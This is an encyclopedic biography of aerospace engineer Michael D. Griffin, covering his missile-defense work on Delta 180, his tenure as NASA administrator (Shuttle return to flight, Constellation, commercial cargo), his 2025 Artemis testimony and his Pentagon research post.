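# Michael D. Griffin: aerospace engineer, NASA administrator and Pentagon research chief

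## Training and early career, 1971–2005

Michael D. Griffin, born in Maryland in 1949, is an American aerospace engineer who ran NASA from 2005 to 2009 and was the Pentagon's chief technology officer from 2018 to 2020. Before running NASA, he worked for space companies and a venture fund financed by the CIA. Between the two posts, he was a professor in Alabama and then ran a defense contractor. The dates below for his early NASA posts come from *Advance Policy Questions for Michael Griffin*, his written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee before his 2018 confirmation.

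| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1980s | Engineer at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory |
| Around 1990 | Deputy for technology, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization |
| August 1991 – March 1993 | NASA associate administrator for exploration |
| March 1993 – January 1994 | NASA chief engineer |
| 1994–2002 | Space Industries International, Orbital Sciences, consulting |
| 2002–2004 | President of In-Q-Tel, the CIA-funded investor |
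| 2004–2005 | Head of the Space Department, Applied Physics Laboratory |
| April 2005 – January 2009 | NASA administrator |
| 2009–2012 | Professor, University of Alabama in Huntsville; afterwards head of Schafer Corporation, a defense contractor |
| February 2018 – July 2020 | Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering |
| Since 2020 | Co-founder of LogiQ, a consulting firm |

Griffin earned a bachelor's degree in physics from Johns Hopkins University in 1971 and continued earning degrees until he was nearly fifty. He received master's degrees in aerospace science (Catholic University of America, 1974), electrical engineering (University of Southern California, 1979), applied physics (Johns Hopkins, 1983), business administration (Loyola, 1990) and civil engineering (George Washington University, 1998). He received his doctorate in aerospace engineering from the University of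 Maryland in 1977, with a thesis in which he computed the flow of gas inside engines. He later taught spacecraft design as an adjunct professor and wrote a textbook on it with James R. French, *Space Vehicle Design*. In an interview with NASA (2007), he said he had shaped his career toward the administrator's job since his early teens.

He first worked on spacecraft operations at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, flight simulators at the Link company, and studies of Mars missions at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He then joined the Applied Physics Laboratory, a Johns Hopkins research center in Maryland that had worked on missiles and satellites for decades. There he analyzed hypersonic tactical missiles, a subject he would return to at the Pentagon, and began working on missile defense.

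### Hitting a missile while its engines burn

President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in March 1983 in the hope of making nuclear missiles useless. Critics called it "Star Wars." The following year the Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), a forerunner of today's Missile Defense Agency, to develop the technology. SDIO had money but few engineers of its own, and in April 1984 it asked the laboratory for technical help.

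A long-range ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes, then coasts under gravity for perhaps twenty more. Defenders would like to hit it during the burn, when it is still one large object with a bright exhaust and has not yet released warheads and decoys. But this is also when it is hardest to intercept. Defenders can use radar to predict where a coasting warhead will be, but a missile under power keeps changing its velocity, so any prediction becomes inaccurate within seconds. A heat-seeking sensor also has to distinguish the missile's body from the brighter exhaust plume. And the burn is so short that the interceptor must already be close by, which for launches deep inside the Soviet Union meant in orbit.

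In 1984 the Army had hit a coasting mock warhead with a ground-launched interceptor during the Homing Overlay Experiment test series. Nobody had attempted an intercept in space with both objects under power, according to *Strategic Defense Initiative*, a history of the laboratory's work that Griffin wrote with Coughlin, Crawford and others. Very few measurements existed of how a rocket plume looks in space.

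### Delta 180

In November 1984 SDIO asked the laboratory to define a flight experiment in support of such an intercept. The laboratory made John Dassoulas program manager and Griffin systems engineer, responsible for making the parts work together. Dassoulas and Griffin recalled in *The Creation of the Delta 180 Program and Its Follow-ons* that the test had to comply with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the interceptor had to look down on its target, and the work had to be done within two years. SDIO then asked what they could do in one year.

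Dassoulas and Griffin therefore designed the interceptor around parts they could get, instead of first working out what an ideal one would need. They ruled out new technology and the Space Shuttle, whose safety reviews would have taken too long, and kept paperwork to a minimum. For guidance, they chose conventional radar over infrared sensors and laser radar because missiles already used it. In hindsight, they thought this choice was too cautious and that they could have used laser radar. Conventional radar seldom produced a direct hit, but they estimated that it would bring an interceptor within 100 feet of its target, so they added a warhead to make up for the miss.

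The Delta rocket was chosen by elimination. Atlas and Titan rockets were unavailable and the Scout was too small, but two or three Deltas had no payload because NASA had moved satellites from the Delta to the Shuttle.

Lawyers from the Pentagon and the State Department then disrupted the team's plan to shoot at a separately launched missile. Under the treaty, such a target could be launched only from Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific or White Sands in New Mexico, and neither suited the experiment. A target launched from anywhere else could not be an intercontinental missile, part of one, or an object moving like one. Griffin's solution was to use the Delta's own second stage, a NASA rocket stage whose engine could restart in orbit. After the Delta carried the interceptor up and released it, the spent stage would become the target.

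By March 1985 the team had found the remaining components. The radar seeker came from the Phoenix, the F-14 fighter's long-range missile, and McDonnell Douglas, which built the Delta, had a spare second-stage engine to power the interceptor. Because the target had a similar engine, the interceptor could not outmaneuver it. The usual homing method, proportional navigation, turns the interceptor in proportion to how fast its line of sight to the target rotates; if that line holds steady while the distance shrinks, the two collide. As a rule of thumb, an interceptor needs at least three times the sideways acceleration of a maneuvering target. Griffin's team had far less than that, so it arranged for the two to meet roughly head-on.

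General James Abrahamson, SDIO's director, approved the mission in April 1985 with a nominal schedule of fourteen months. In response to questions at his briefing, the team had decided to start the final run from 220 kilometers apart instead of 20, and to add a coasting period to keep the closing speed within the Phoenix radar's limit.

The Delta lifted off from Cape Canaveral on September 5, 1986. Interceptor and target separated in orbit, and for more than two hours the target stage's instruments observed the interceptor, the Earth and a research rocket launched from White Sands for the purpose. When the two craft were 220 kilometers apart, both fired their engines to approach each other. They coasted, fired again at 60 kilometers, and collided about two and three-quarter hours after launch at a closing speed of 2.9 kilometers per second. The interceptor hit the target directly, which was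 more accurate than the team had designed for.

The target carried a science module, which SDIO had allowed only on condition that no fault in it could disturb the intercept. Its sensors included an infrared seeker from an existing missile, an infrared telescope, an ultraviolet and visible-light instrument, and the first laser radar in space. They recorded rocket plumes across the spectrum, and ultraviolet sensing, previously in doubt, became an established way to identify boosters. Data on the debris improved models of collisions at orbital speed.

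Coughlin and colleagues report that the project cost $150 million and took fourteen months, compared with a normal $300–500 million and three to five years. Both project figures are somewhat low. The Space Review's *Smashing satellites as part of the Delta 180 Strategic Defense Initiative mission* adds $42 million for the rocket, and nearly sixteen months passed between the kickoff meeting and the launch. The normal range is also an estimate by people who ran the program. But even $192 million is well below that range, and nobody disputes that the project was fast.

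The intercept tested guidance, as Griffin told the historian Aaron Bateman in 2020, and left the problem of finding an uncooperative missile for later. The target flew a path the team had planned and carried a reflector that strengthened its radar echo. SDIO's announcement on the day of the test named data on rocket signatures as the main objective and did not mention the collision. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists, a critic of the program, accused the Pentagon of staying vague beforehand so that a miss would not look like a failure. The Space Review also doubts that hardware borrowed in such haste contributed much to later defenses. Griffin's official Department of Defense biography, *Michael D. Griffin*, credits him with a key role in the first space-to-space intercept of "a ballistic missile in powered flight." The target was in powered flight, but the team had chosen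 it because it was not a ballistic missile.

Two more flights followed. Delta 181, launched in February 1988, dealt with the coasting phase. It released test objects and observed them with seven instruments while making more than 200 maneuvers. Dassoulas and Griffin do not mention a role for Griffin on this flight, but his Department of Defense biography includes a mission matching its description among those he helped conceive and direct. He was technical director of Delta 183, also called Delta Star, while working as a consultant to SDIO. SDIO had wanted a simple payload in four months. To save time, the engineers replaced the usual series of design reviews with a single "Only Design Review." But the mission grew, and it flew in March 1989, about ten months later than first planned. It then ran for nine months instead of the expected three and completed 126 experiments.

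### Prototypes and requirements

When governments buy complicated machines, officials normally write the requirements first, meaning everything the system must do, and a contractor then builds to them. In a 2013 interview with NASA, the agency's Alan Lindenmoyer described the routine as defining the requirements, hiring a prime contractor and paying the full cost. The alternative is to build and test a prototype first to learn what works, and then settle the final requirements.

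A list of requirements written in advance gives rival bidders the same target and lets the buyer check the product against it. But officials write the list when they know least about what is feasible, and every later correction takes time. Building a prototype helps them learn what is feasible early, but a prototype may work once for the people who built it and still be impossible to mass-produce or maintain in the field.

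Abrahamson told reporters that Delta 180 involved no prototype weapons, but Griffin learned from the project what a team can do when it starts with available parts and a deadline. Three decades later, in his answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, he proposed lowering risk through faster experiments and prototypes, and trying quicker ways of buying before a system became a major program. He also included operational testing before full production. Coughlin and colleagues had acknowledged that the Delta Star method suited experiments and that many programs could not work that way.

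### From SDIO to NASA and industry

By 1990 Griffin was working at SDIO itself, overseeing technology across the organization after earlier engineering individual flights. SDIO's main hope was then Brilliant Pebbles, a proposed system of many small interceptors in orbit. Each would detect a rising missile on its own and, once authorized, steer into the missile's path.

NASA hired Griffin in August 1991 to lead exploration, which then meant planning for President George H. W. Bush's proposal to send people back to the Moon and on to Mars. Congress never funded the proposal. Robert Zubrin, an engineer with a plan for cheaper Mars missions, later said that Griffin took the plan to NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin.

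When Griffin became NASA's chief engineer in March 1993, the space station was well over budget and in the middle of a redesign. NASA planned to launch it in pieces on dozens of Shuttle flights. A team under Griffin concluded that a new heavy rocket could launch the station in half a dozen flights, each carrying as much as four or five Shuttles. NASA stayed with the Shuttle. Griffin told NASA in 2007 that if it had chosen the new rocket, the station would have been finished by then and Americans would probably have been back on the Moon. That assessment leaves out the risk that the new rocket would also have been late and over budget. Griffin returned to the design as administrator.

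He left for industry in January 1994. According to In-Q-Tel's 2002 announcement of his appointment there, he was first a senior vice president at Space Industries International in Houston and then joined Orbital Sciences, a maker of small rockets and satellites. At Orbital he was chief technical officer, ran the space systems business and then headed Magellan, its satellite-navigation subsidiary. Some biographies place him at Orbital in 1991, which conflicts with the dates he gave the Senate.

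### The Heritage report and its critics

The Clinton administration canceled Brilliant Pebbles, and in 1995 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, convened a study team under Henry Cooper, a former SDIO director, to revive the case for missile defense. The team reported in June 1995 and published an update, *Defending America* (1996), the following March. Its plan included sensors and interceptors on many satellites in low orbit. Some biographies name Griffin as the update's author. However, it appeared under the team's name, and a critical account of the campaign by the Carnegie Endowment (1997) does not list him among the team's members, so how much of it he wrote is unclear.

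Supporters of missile defense thought the obstacle was political. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Americans Still Vulnerable to Missile Attack*, the country had spent nearly $50 billion since 1983 and still had no effective defense, although the technology was ready and affordable. Opponents cited the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the Heritage Foundation's *The Missile Defense Act of 1995* dismissed as outmoded. That dispute ended when the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. Opponents also argued that the threat did not justify the effort; the Federation of American Scientists (1996) wrote of "Cold War nostalgia."

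The lasting objection to space-based interceptors is the number required. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about ninety minutes and spends only a few of them within reach of any given launch site, so keeping one interceptor in position requires many others elsewhere in orbit. A study by the American Physical Society put the interceptors' total weight at 2,000 metric tons. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) calculated that launching them at the prevailing price of $22,000 per kilogram would cost $44 billion, excluding the cost of the interceptors themselves.

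Launch has since become far cheaper, and SpaceX operates more than 10,000 satellites. This removes part of the problem, but the number of interceptors is still a serious burden (Foreign Policy Research Institute, *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, 2026). Griffin has been selective about which version to build. He argued in 2025 that physics and budgets would decide the matter and that hitting missiles in mid-course was the easier task (Sherman, *Griffin*, 2025). Sherman also reported a cost study whose estimates ran from tens of billions of dollars to several trillion. A missile coasts for much longer than it burns, so each mid-course interceptor can cover more ground, but it has to tell warheads from decoys. Griffin later returned to the idea of many small satellites in low orbit with the Space Development Agency.

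### Moscow, In-Q-Tel and the return to the laboratory

In early 2002 Griffin, by then a consultant, traveled to Russia with Elon Musk, an internet entrepreneur who wanted to send a small greenhouse to Mars and hoped to buy old intercontinental missiles to launch it. They bought none, and on the flight home Musk decided to build rockets himself. He then founded SpaceX. Griffin considered becoming its chief engineer but joined In-Q-Tel that August as president and chief operating officer.

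In-Q-Tel is an independent nonprofit that the CIA created in the late 1990s and funds. At the time, much of the technology an intelligence agency wanted was coming from young companies that did not sell to the government. In-Q-Tel invests in such companies, often alongside private investors, and can pay to adapt their products to the agency's needs. The companies must still find other customers, so the CIA pays only part of the development cost and gets products that a commercial market helps keep up to date. Griffin later said he had tried to apply this experience to NASA's commercial cargo contracts.

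In 2004 he returned to the Applied Physics Laboratory as head of the Space Department, where he had been a systems engineer twenty years before. The department was then building New Horizons, the probe that flew past Pluto in 2015. An asteroid is named after him for his part in the mission. He had been there about a year when the Senate confirmed him as NASA administrator on April 13, 2005.

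## Running NASA, 2005–2009, and the years in Huntsville

When Griffin took over NASA in April 2005, the Space Shuttle had not flown for more than two years. On February 1, 2003, Columbia had broken up on its way back from orbit, killing its seven astronauts. Foam insulation had come off the fuel tank at launch and knocked a hole in the wing, and managers had not recognized how serious the damage was.

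President George W. Bush had decided most of what Griffin would have to do at NASA before appointing him. In January 2004, Bush directed the agency to return the Shuttle to flight, finish the International Space Station, retire the Shuttle in 2010, fly a new crew vehicle by 2014 and land people on the Moon by 2020. Money saved by retiring the Shuttle was supposed to pay for the lunar program, so a delay in one part of the plan would delay the rest.

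### The July 2006 launch and Hubble

In July 2005, Discovery made the first flight after the accident and lost another large piece of foam, which missed the spacecraft. Over the following year, NASA removed the long foam ramp that the piece had come from. That left the "ice-frost ramps," more than thirty foam coverings on the brackets that hold pipes to the tank. They prevent ice from forming, because falling ice is as dangerous as falling foam. Engineers had designed new ones, but these did worse than the old ones in the wind tunnel, according to Spaceflight Now's *Shuttle launch date set despite safety objections* (2006).

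Griffin could wait for a better ramp design or fly a few times with the old one. NASA rated the ramps "probable/catastrophic" on its risk chart, meaning that over the remaining life of the program they would probably shed foam with catastrophic results. At the review in June 2006, safety chief Bryan O'Connor and chief engineer Chris Scolese both voted against launching. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) quoted a group of propulsion engineers from three NASA centers who called the risk unacceptable. Most of the review board voted to fly, and Griffin set the launch for July 1.

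He disputed the rating itself, telling reporters that the Shuttle had flown 114 times with these ramps and that they had never caused the loss of a vehicle (SpaceRef, *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)*, 2006). But if the ramps had carried a 2.6 percent risk per flight, there would still have been a one-in-twenty chance of 114 flights without a loss. At that rate, the chance of losing a Shuttle would be about one in three over the sixteen flights Griffin mentioned, and about 8 percent over three flights. The record therefore could not disprove the rating, but it gave some support to his narrower claim that NASA could fly a few times while it redesigned the ramps.

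His better argument was that falling foam would not stop the Shuttle from reaching orbit, new cameras would show any damage, and the astronauts could wait on the space station for a rescue. The dissenters accepted this. In a joint statement published by NASA (2006), O'Connor and Scolese still wanted the ramps redesigned first but said they believed the crew could return safely. One weakness was that the rescue Shuttle would have had to launch with the same kind of ramps.

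Griffin also weighed the 2010 deadline. The board that investigated Columbia had criticized schedule pressure, and he argued that waiting in 2006 would only increase that pressure later, perhaps forcing NASA to fly six missions in the final year. He acknowledged that he was risking the program, because he would move to shut it down if NASA lost another Shuttle, even if the crew was safe.

Discovery launched on July 4 after weather delays and returned without serious damage. Station assembly resumed that September and finished in 2011, and no one died on the remaining Shuttle flights. The good outcome is weak evidence about the odds Griffin accepted, because a flight with a risk of a few percent usually succeeds. His reasoning about the crew is stronger because it did not depend on the foam staying in place.

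The same reasoning made the Hubble Space Telescope a harder case, because a Shuttle in Hubble's orbit cannot reach the station. Griffin's predecessor, Sean O'Keefe, had canceled the last repair mission for safety reasons in 2004 and had NASA study a robotic one. Griffin dropped the robotic mission, waited until crews had practiced inspecting and repairing the heat shield in orbit, and approved a Shuttle mission in October 2006. Since the crew could not shelter at the station, he had a second Shuttle stand ready to rescue them. Atlantis flew the mission in May 2009, four months after he left office. Its crew installed two new instruments and repaired two others, and Hubble was still observing more than fifteen years later.

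### Constellation

Griffin's largest decision was how to replace the Shuttle. He inherited a plan to fund two competing capsule designs and spend more than $2 billion a year on exploration systems and technology. Each trip to the Moon would have required as many as nine launches. He cut the technology spending, decided to pick one contractor early, and asked for a capsule by 2011 to minimize the time American astronauts would depend on Russian rockets. As with Delta 180, he wanted to build from existing parts.

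In May 2005 Griffin gave a team of about twenty people three months to choose the rockets. The architecture study NASA published afterwards compared the Delta IV and Atlas V, which the Air Force used to launch satellites, with rockets that reused the Shuttle's boosters, engines and tanks. The team chose the Shuttle parts and proposed two rockets. Ares I, a single Shuttle booster with a new upper stage, would launch the crew in the Orion capsule. The much larger Ares V would launch the lunar lander and the stage that would push both craft from Earth orbit to the Moon. NASA called the program Constellation.

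NASA (2008) defended the decision in large part by the number of launches. Because every launch and docking can fail, NASA allowed no more than three launches per Moon mission, and the existing military rockets would have needed more than seven. Even the heaviest versions of those rockets needed new upper stages to carry Orion, and NASA would have had to modify their engines and either strengthen their structures or prove them safe enough for people. NASA also wanted to keep the Shuttle's workforce and factories going until Ares V needed them, and it cited a 2005 law among its reasons.

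For the crew rocket alone, the contest was closer. The study gave these estimates, with costs relative to the design it selected:

| Crew rocket | Development cost | Cost per flight | Estimated risk of losing the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-segment Shuttle booster, Shuttle main engine (selected) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 in 2,021 |
| Five-segment booster, J-2S engine | 1.30 | 0.96 | 1 in 1,918 |
| Delta IV with new upper stage | 1.03 | 1.11 | 1 in 1,100 |
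| Atlas V with new upper stage | 1.18 | 1.00 | 1 in 957 |

The Delta IV would have cost only 3 percent more to develop. The Atlas figure assumed that NASA would pay to produce the rocket's Russian engine in the United States, although the Air Force already required Lockheed Martin to be able to produce it there. The main difference between the candidates was the estimated risk to the crew, and none of these designs had flown.

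In early 2006 NASA changed the design. It gave up on starting a Shuttle main engine in mid-air and moved to a five-segment booster and a new engine, the J-2X, which Ares V would also use. NASA expected the changes to both rockets to save more than $5 billion over the life of the program. But the new Ares I closely resembled an option that the study had passed over as 30 percent more expensive to develop and too slow for 2011. By the study's numbers, an upgraded Delta IV would now have cost about a fifth less to develop than the new Ares I. Part of the extra money would pay for development that Ares V also needed, so the expense made sense only if NASA went on to build Ares V.

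NASA defended the choice by citing a Congressional Budget Office study that found Shuttle-derived rockets were the cheapest way to keep the number of launches low but did not assess safety. NASA also quoted a favorable passage from a Government Accountability Office report on Ares I with "challenging knowledge gaps" in its title.

In 2009 the Obama administration asked a committee under Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, to review the program. Its final report, published by NASA, found that the first Ares I and Orion flights to the station had slipped from 2012 to 2015 and would probably slip at least two more years. NASA planned to retire the station in early 2016, so on that schedule Ares I would have been ready too late to serve it. The committee was also not convinced that enough was known to rank such rockets by safety, which weakened the main argument for choosing Ares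 I over the Delta IV. Cowen (2009) reported that Augustine said the rocket was too costly for a "trucking service" to low orbit.

The committee viewed Griffin's original decision more favorably. It called the architecture reasonable given the funding NASA had expected, and it thought engineers could solve the technical problems. But that funding had not arrived, and under the 2010 budget plan no program to send people beyond low Earth orbit was viable. The committee thought that another $3 billion or so a year would make one possible. Griffin, by then out of office, argued that the government should supply the money instead of changing the program. But his plan left little room for a shortfall. It relied on savings from closing the Shuttle and the station, which was still years away, and it had NASA build a dedicated crew rocket before starting on the one that could reach the Moon.

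President Barack Obama proposed canceling Constellation in February 2010, when NASA had spent about $9 billion on it. That October, Congress passed a law that kept a version of Orion and ordered a new heavy rocket, the Space Launch System, built largely from Shuttle and Ares technology. Its boosters are the five-segment ones developed for Ares I. Despite this law, Griffin and his colleague Lisa Porter wrote in *Witness Statement for the Hearing Strategic Trajectories* (2025) that Constellation was canceled without significant objection from Congress.

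Ares I flew once, in October 2009, in a $445 million test with a dummy upper stage. Orion first carried people in April 2026, when four astronauts flew around the Moon on Artemis II, part of NASA's current lunar program. Brian Babin, chairman of the House science committee, called the flight "almost flawless" in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at NASA FY27 Budget Hearing*. The flight came fourteen years after Orion was due to make its first trips to the space station under Griffin's 2005 schedule.

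### Paying for cargo by milestones

The station would also need supplies after the Shuttle retired. Griffin set aside about $500 million for Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS), a program modeled on his work at In-Q-Tel. NASA usually paid a company's full costs. Under COTS, it agreed with each company on milestones, such as completing a design review, raising private money or flying a test, and paid a fixed amount for each one the company met. Companies received nothing for a milestone they missed and had to cover any overspending themselves. In exchange, NASA gave up much of its usual control over the design.

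In early 2004, NASA planned to give Kistler Aerospace a contract worth about $227 million without competition. SpaceX protested to the Government Accountability Office, and NASA withdrew the award that summer. Griffin became administrator the next year, and NASA opened the COTS competition in 2006. Some accounts say that he created COTS out of the Kistler contract after SpaceX protested, but the protest came before he arrived.

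About twenty companies applied. In August 2006 NASA chose SpaceX, for up to $278 million, and Rocketplane Kistler, the former Kistler company renamed under a new owner, for up to $207 million. SpaceX had launched one rocket by then, and it had failed. Rocketplane Kistler could not raise the private money it had promised, so NASA ended the agreement in October 2007 after paying about $32 million. NASA held a new competition for the remaining money and in February 2008 chose Orbital Sciences, Griffin's former employer, for $170 million. Griffin later said he had left the selection to Scott Horowitz, his head of exploration. His statement can apply only to the 2006 awards, because Horowitz had left NASA before Orbital won.

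The method worked as intended when Rocketplane Kistler failed, since NASA lost about 15 percent of what it had committed to the company and still ended up with two suppliers. The method also had a limit, because the company depended on investors and NASA could do little to save it when they did not invest.

In December 2008, a few weeks before Griffin left, NASA ordered the deliveries themselves. SpaceX received $1.6 billion for twelve flights, or $133 million each, and Orbital $1.9 billion for eight, or about $238 million each. The prices were closer by weight, at $80,000 per kilogram for SpaceX and $95,000 for Orbital, based on the minimum of 20 metric tons that each company had to deliver in total. Neither had yet sent a spacecraft to the station. SpaceX had first reached orbit only that September, after three failures, and Elon Musk later credited the order with saving the company from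 bankruptcy.

Both suppliers reached the station late, SpaceX's Dragon capsule in May 2012 and Orbital's Cygnus in September 2013. NASA later estimated that developing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket by its traditional methods would have cost almost $4 billion, or $1.7 billion under more commercial assumptions. SpaceX had spent about $300 million. Cost models are rough, especially for a company unlike those they were based on, but only a very large error would erase that difference.

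Griffin was willing to rely on companies to carry cargo before he would rely on them to carry crews. COTS included an option for crew transport, but he left it unfunded while NASA built Ares I. In 2020 SpaceX flew NASA astronauts to the station on Falcon 9, which was the job NASA had first designed Ares I to do.

### Science cuts and climate remarks

In 2005 Griffin promised not to move "one thin dime" from science to human spaceflight. That November NASA cut funding for life-science research, much of it at Ames Research Center in California, by 80 percent. The February 2006 budget postponed a mission to Jupiter's icy moons and two observatories meant to find planets around other stars. One account puts the reduction in space research at about 25 percent. The science budget as a whole still rose slightly, but NASA planned to spend roughly $3 billion less on science over five years than it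 had planned a year earlier. Griffin had broken his promise as he had worded it. He blamed a $3.2 billion shortfall, pointed out that he had cut human spaceflight too, and said NASA could not afford everything its supporters wanted. Science still received nearly a third of the budget, and the National Research Council agreed that NASA had too little money for its tasks.

On May 31, 2007, Griffin told National Public Radio that he had no doubt the planet was warming but was not sure it was a problem "we must wrestle with." He said that calling it one assumed today's climate was the best possible, and that it was arrogant for anyone to decide that for everyone else. James Hansen, NASA's leading climate scientist, answered that the remarks showed "arrogance and ignorance" and that warming would probably harm millions. Jerry Mahlman of the National Center for Atmospheric Research suggested that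 Griffin was either "totally clueless" or an ideologue. Griffin also overlooked the usual reason for concern, which is that farms and cities depend on the climate they were built for, whether or not it is ideal. On June 4 he apologized to staff at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for the controversy and said he should have stayed out of an issue that had become more political than technical, but he did not withdraw his opinion.

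### Huntsville, Schafer and the Moon again

Griffin left NASA on January 20, 2009, when Obama took office. That April he became a professor of mechanical and aerospace engineering at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, the city where NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center was developing the Ares rockets. He also directed the university's Center for System Studies, which examined why large engineering projects fail even when their managers follow accepted procedures. In a 2010 conference paper, *How Do We Fix System Engineering?*, he argued that the field had concentrated on process and neglected the quality of the design. In his view, a good design does what its builders intended, tolerates disturbances, uses resources efficiently and has few unintended effects. He did not offer a way to measure these qualities, which he presented as a task for research.

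In 2012 he became head of the Schafer Corporation, which supplied engineering and technical advice to defense agencies. He stayed in the industry until his Pentagon appointment.

On December 4, 2025, Griffin told a House subcommittee that China was going to the Moon and that NASA should start over, canceling Artemis III, then planned as the first Artemis landing, and the missions after it. A member asked the four witnesses whether NASA would get there before China. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Getting Back to the Moon Before China No Sure Bet* (2025), Griffin saw "no possible way" with the existing plan, and the other three witnesses' answers ranged from "maybe" to very pessimistic.

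Griffin objected to refueling in space. The landers that NASA had ordered from SpaceX and Blue Origin must take on very cold liquid propellants in orbit, from perhaps ten to twenty tanker flights in SpaceX's case, and then wait up to 60 or 90 days for the crew. Meanwhile the Sun warms the tanks and the propellant boils away. In his written statement, Griffin cited modeled losses of 1.5 percent of the liquid oxygen and 5 percent of the liquid hydrogen per day for a lightly insulated stage. If those rates apply to whatever is left each day, about 40 percent of the oxygen and less than 5 percent of the hydrogen would remain after 60 days. Active refrigeration might reduce the loss to 0.1 percent a day, but nobody had demonstrated that in space. SpaceX's lander burns methane instead of hydrogen, and Griffin acknowledged that no flight data existed for that combination.

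He also calculated that a sequence of fifteen operations, each with a 98 percent chance of success, would fail about a quarter of the time. He called such figures optimistic because real failures often share a cause. That reasoning is mistaken, because if each operation stays 98 percent reliable, shared causes make it more likely that all fifteen succeed. Shared causes do weaken NASA's fallback of launching another tanker after a failure, since one design flaw could ground every tanker, as Griffin also pointed out.

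He and Porter proposed landing four people with two launches, using the Space Launch System, Orion and a lander based on existing technology. The plan relied on the surviving parts of his own program. For later missions he suggested a competition for heavy rockets modeled on COTS. Behind the Black's *House hearing on Artemis yesterday signals strong doubts about the program* replied that settling the solar system will require refueling in space anyway. Griffin had conceded much of this in January 2024, when he called storing cold propellants critical in the long run but unlikely to be ready soon. The dispute is therefore whether the next landing should wait for this technology.

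NASA flew Artemis II four months later and revised the plan for later missions rather than starting over. At a budget hearing that spring, NASA administrator Jared Isaacman said the agency had the money to keep flying the Space Launch System through Artemis V, according to *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Praises Artemis II Success*, published by Britt's office.

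## Running Pentagon research, 2018–2020

Griffin returned to government in February 2018 as the first Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering since 1986. Until then, a single under secretary had been responsible for developing, buying and maintaining military technology. In 2016 Congress ordered the Pentagon to divide that job between two officials by February 1, 2018. Griffin took research and engineering, and another under secretary took acquisition and sustainment.

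### A new post and its powers

Members of Congress believed the United States was losing its technical lead and that the purchasing office's heavy management controls were slowing new ideas. The Pentagon's leaders opposed the split, according to Thomas (2017), in *Former NASA Administrator Mike Griffin Picked for New Defense Research and Engineering*. They feared it would cut the links between the people who develop a technology and the people who buy it. Promising inventions already got stuck between the two groups so often that officials called the gap the "valley of death." Congress answered that some tension between the two offices was healthy and that good leaders could manage it.

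On April 17, 2018, eight weeks into the job, Griffin told a House hearing that his supposedly sweeping powers were powers "to offer advice" (House Armed Services Committee, *Promoting DOD's Culture of Innovation*, 2019). The next day he told senators that he could not direct funding or programs. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already pointed out before his confirmation that he would have less authority than the old under secretary. Griffin wanted the kind of authority over the armed services' programs that a company's vice president for programs has, leaving managers in charge but able to overrule one who goes off course.

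He had more power over the agencies in his own organization. Besides the Pentagon's laboratories, he oversaw:

| Agency | Task |
|---|---|
| Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) | High-risk, long-term research |
| Missile Defense Agency | Defenses against missiles |
| Defense Innovation Unit | Adapting commercial technology, often from young companies |
| Test Resource Management Center | Planning for test ranges and facilities |
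| Strategic Capabilities Office (from 2018 until Congress moved it) | New uses for existing weapons and technology |
| Space Development Agency (from March 2019) | Large numbers of small satellites |

He also had the final say on purchasing decisions at the Missile Defense Agency and the Space Development Agency. In August 2019 he canceled the Redesigned Kill Vehicle, a planned replacement for the part of a ground-based interceptor that hits the warhead. The decision stunned both houses of Congress, according to Breaking Defense's *More DoD Resignations* (2020).

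### Speed and controls

Griffin argued that because technology and scientific talent were now available around the world, the advantage would go to whoever fielded new systems fastest, and that the Pentagon's procedures were holding it back. He told Mac Thornberry, the House committee's chairman, that the country could keep its preeminence or its processes, but not both. Griffin's written testimony for the April 17 hearing arrived that morning, too late for members to read. Thornberry blamed the layers of officials who had to approve it, but Griffin said the delay was his own fault.

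Griffin described a four-star general who wanted money to buy drones so his people could experiment with ways to stop a swarm. Griffin had told him that neither of them had the power to provide it. Representative Austin Scott asked which law prevented this. Griffin conceded that none did, and said officials assumed they could not do anything without documented permission. But he added that he could spend money only on purposes Congress had funded. The Pentagon could change officials' assumption by itself, but no internal reform would remove the funding limit, which follows from Congress's constitutional control of spending.

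Griffin, who had run a defense contractor until the year before, also objected to the cost of federal auditing. Small companies produce many of the new ideas but often cannot afford the accounting systems that government auditors demand. He thought officials were shutting out innovators by trying to prevent every misspent dollar. He wanted the Pentagon to act more like a commercial customer, checking that goods arrived on time and leaving the accounts to the seller.

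Griffin acknowledged that the controls exist because officials must be able to show how they spent public money. NASA could relax them under COTS because it paid fixed sums. Much weapons development has only one customer and no market price. When the government pays a contractor's actual costs, auditing is one of its main protections against overcharging, so Griffin's remedy works best where a fixed price is possible.

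Griffin repeated his case for building prototypes before writing requirements, adding that officials who have to write requirements first will ask only for what they already know they can get. Military programs also fail when officials ask for something nobody knows how to build, and early prototypes would help in both cases. But managers would have to be free to break hardware without being punished. Griffin told the senators to blame him if he did not deliver a 100-kilowatt laser weapon within a few years, but not if a test failed along the way (Senate Armed Services Committee's *Accelerating New Technologies to Meet Emerging Threats* (2020)).

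### Hypersonic weapons and lasers

Griffin's priorities included artificial intelligence, microelectronics and quantum science, but he put hypersonic weapons first. He said China had a fairly mature system that could deliver non-nuclear warheads over thousands of kilometers. Radar can detect a ballistic missile from far away because it climbs high above the atmosphere, but a hypersonic missile can fly lower and change course. Griffin said American forces would not detect one until it was within several hundred kilometers. At five times the speed of sound, it would cover the last 500 kilometers in five or six minutes.

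Griffin was most concerned about aircraft carriers, which the United States uses to project power far from home. If China could sink them from its own territory, the Navy might have to stay away. He wanted American hypersonic weapons that could threaten Chinese forces in the same way, and defenses against China's. An American missile might deter an attack or destroy a launcher, but it cannot stop a missile already in flight.

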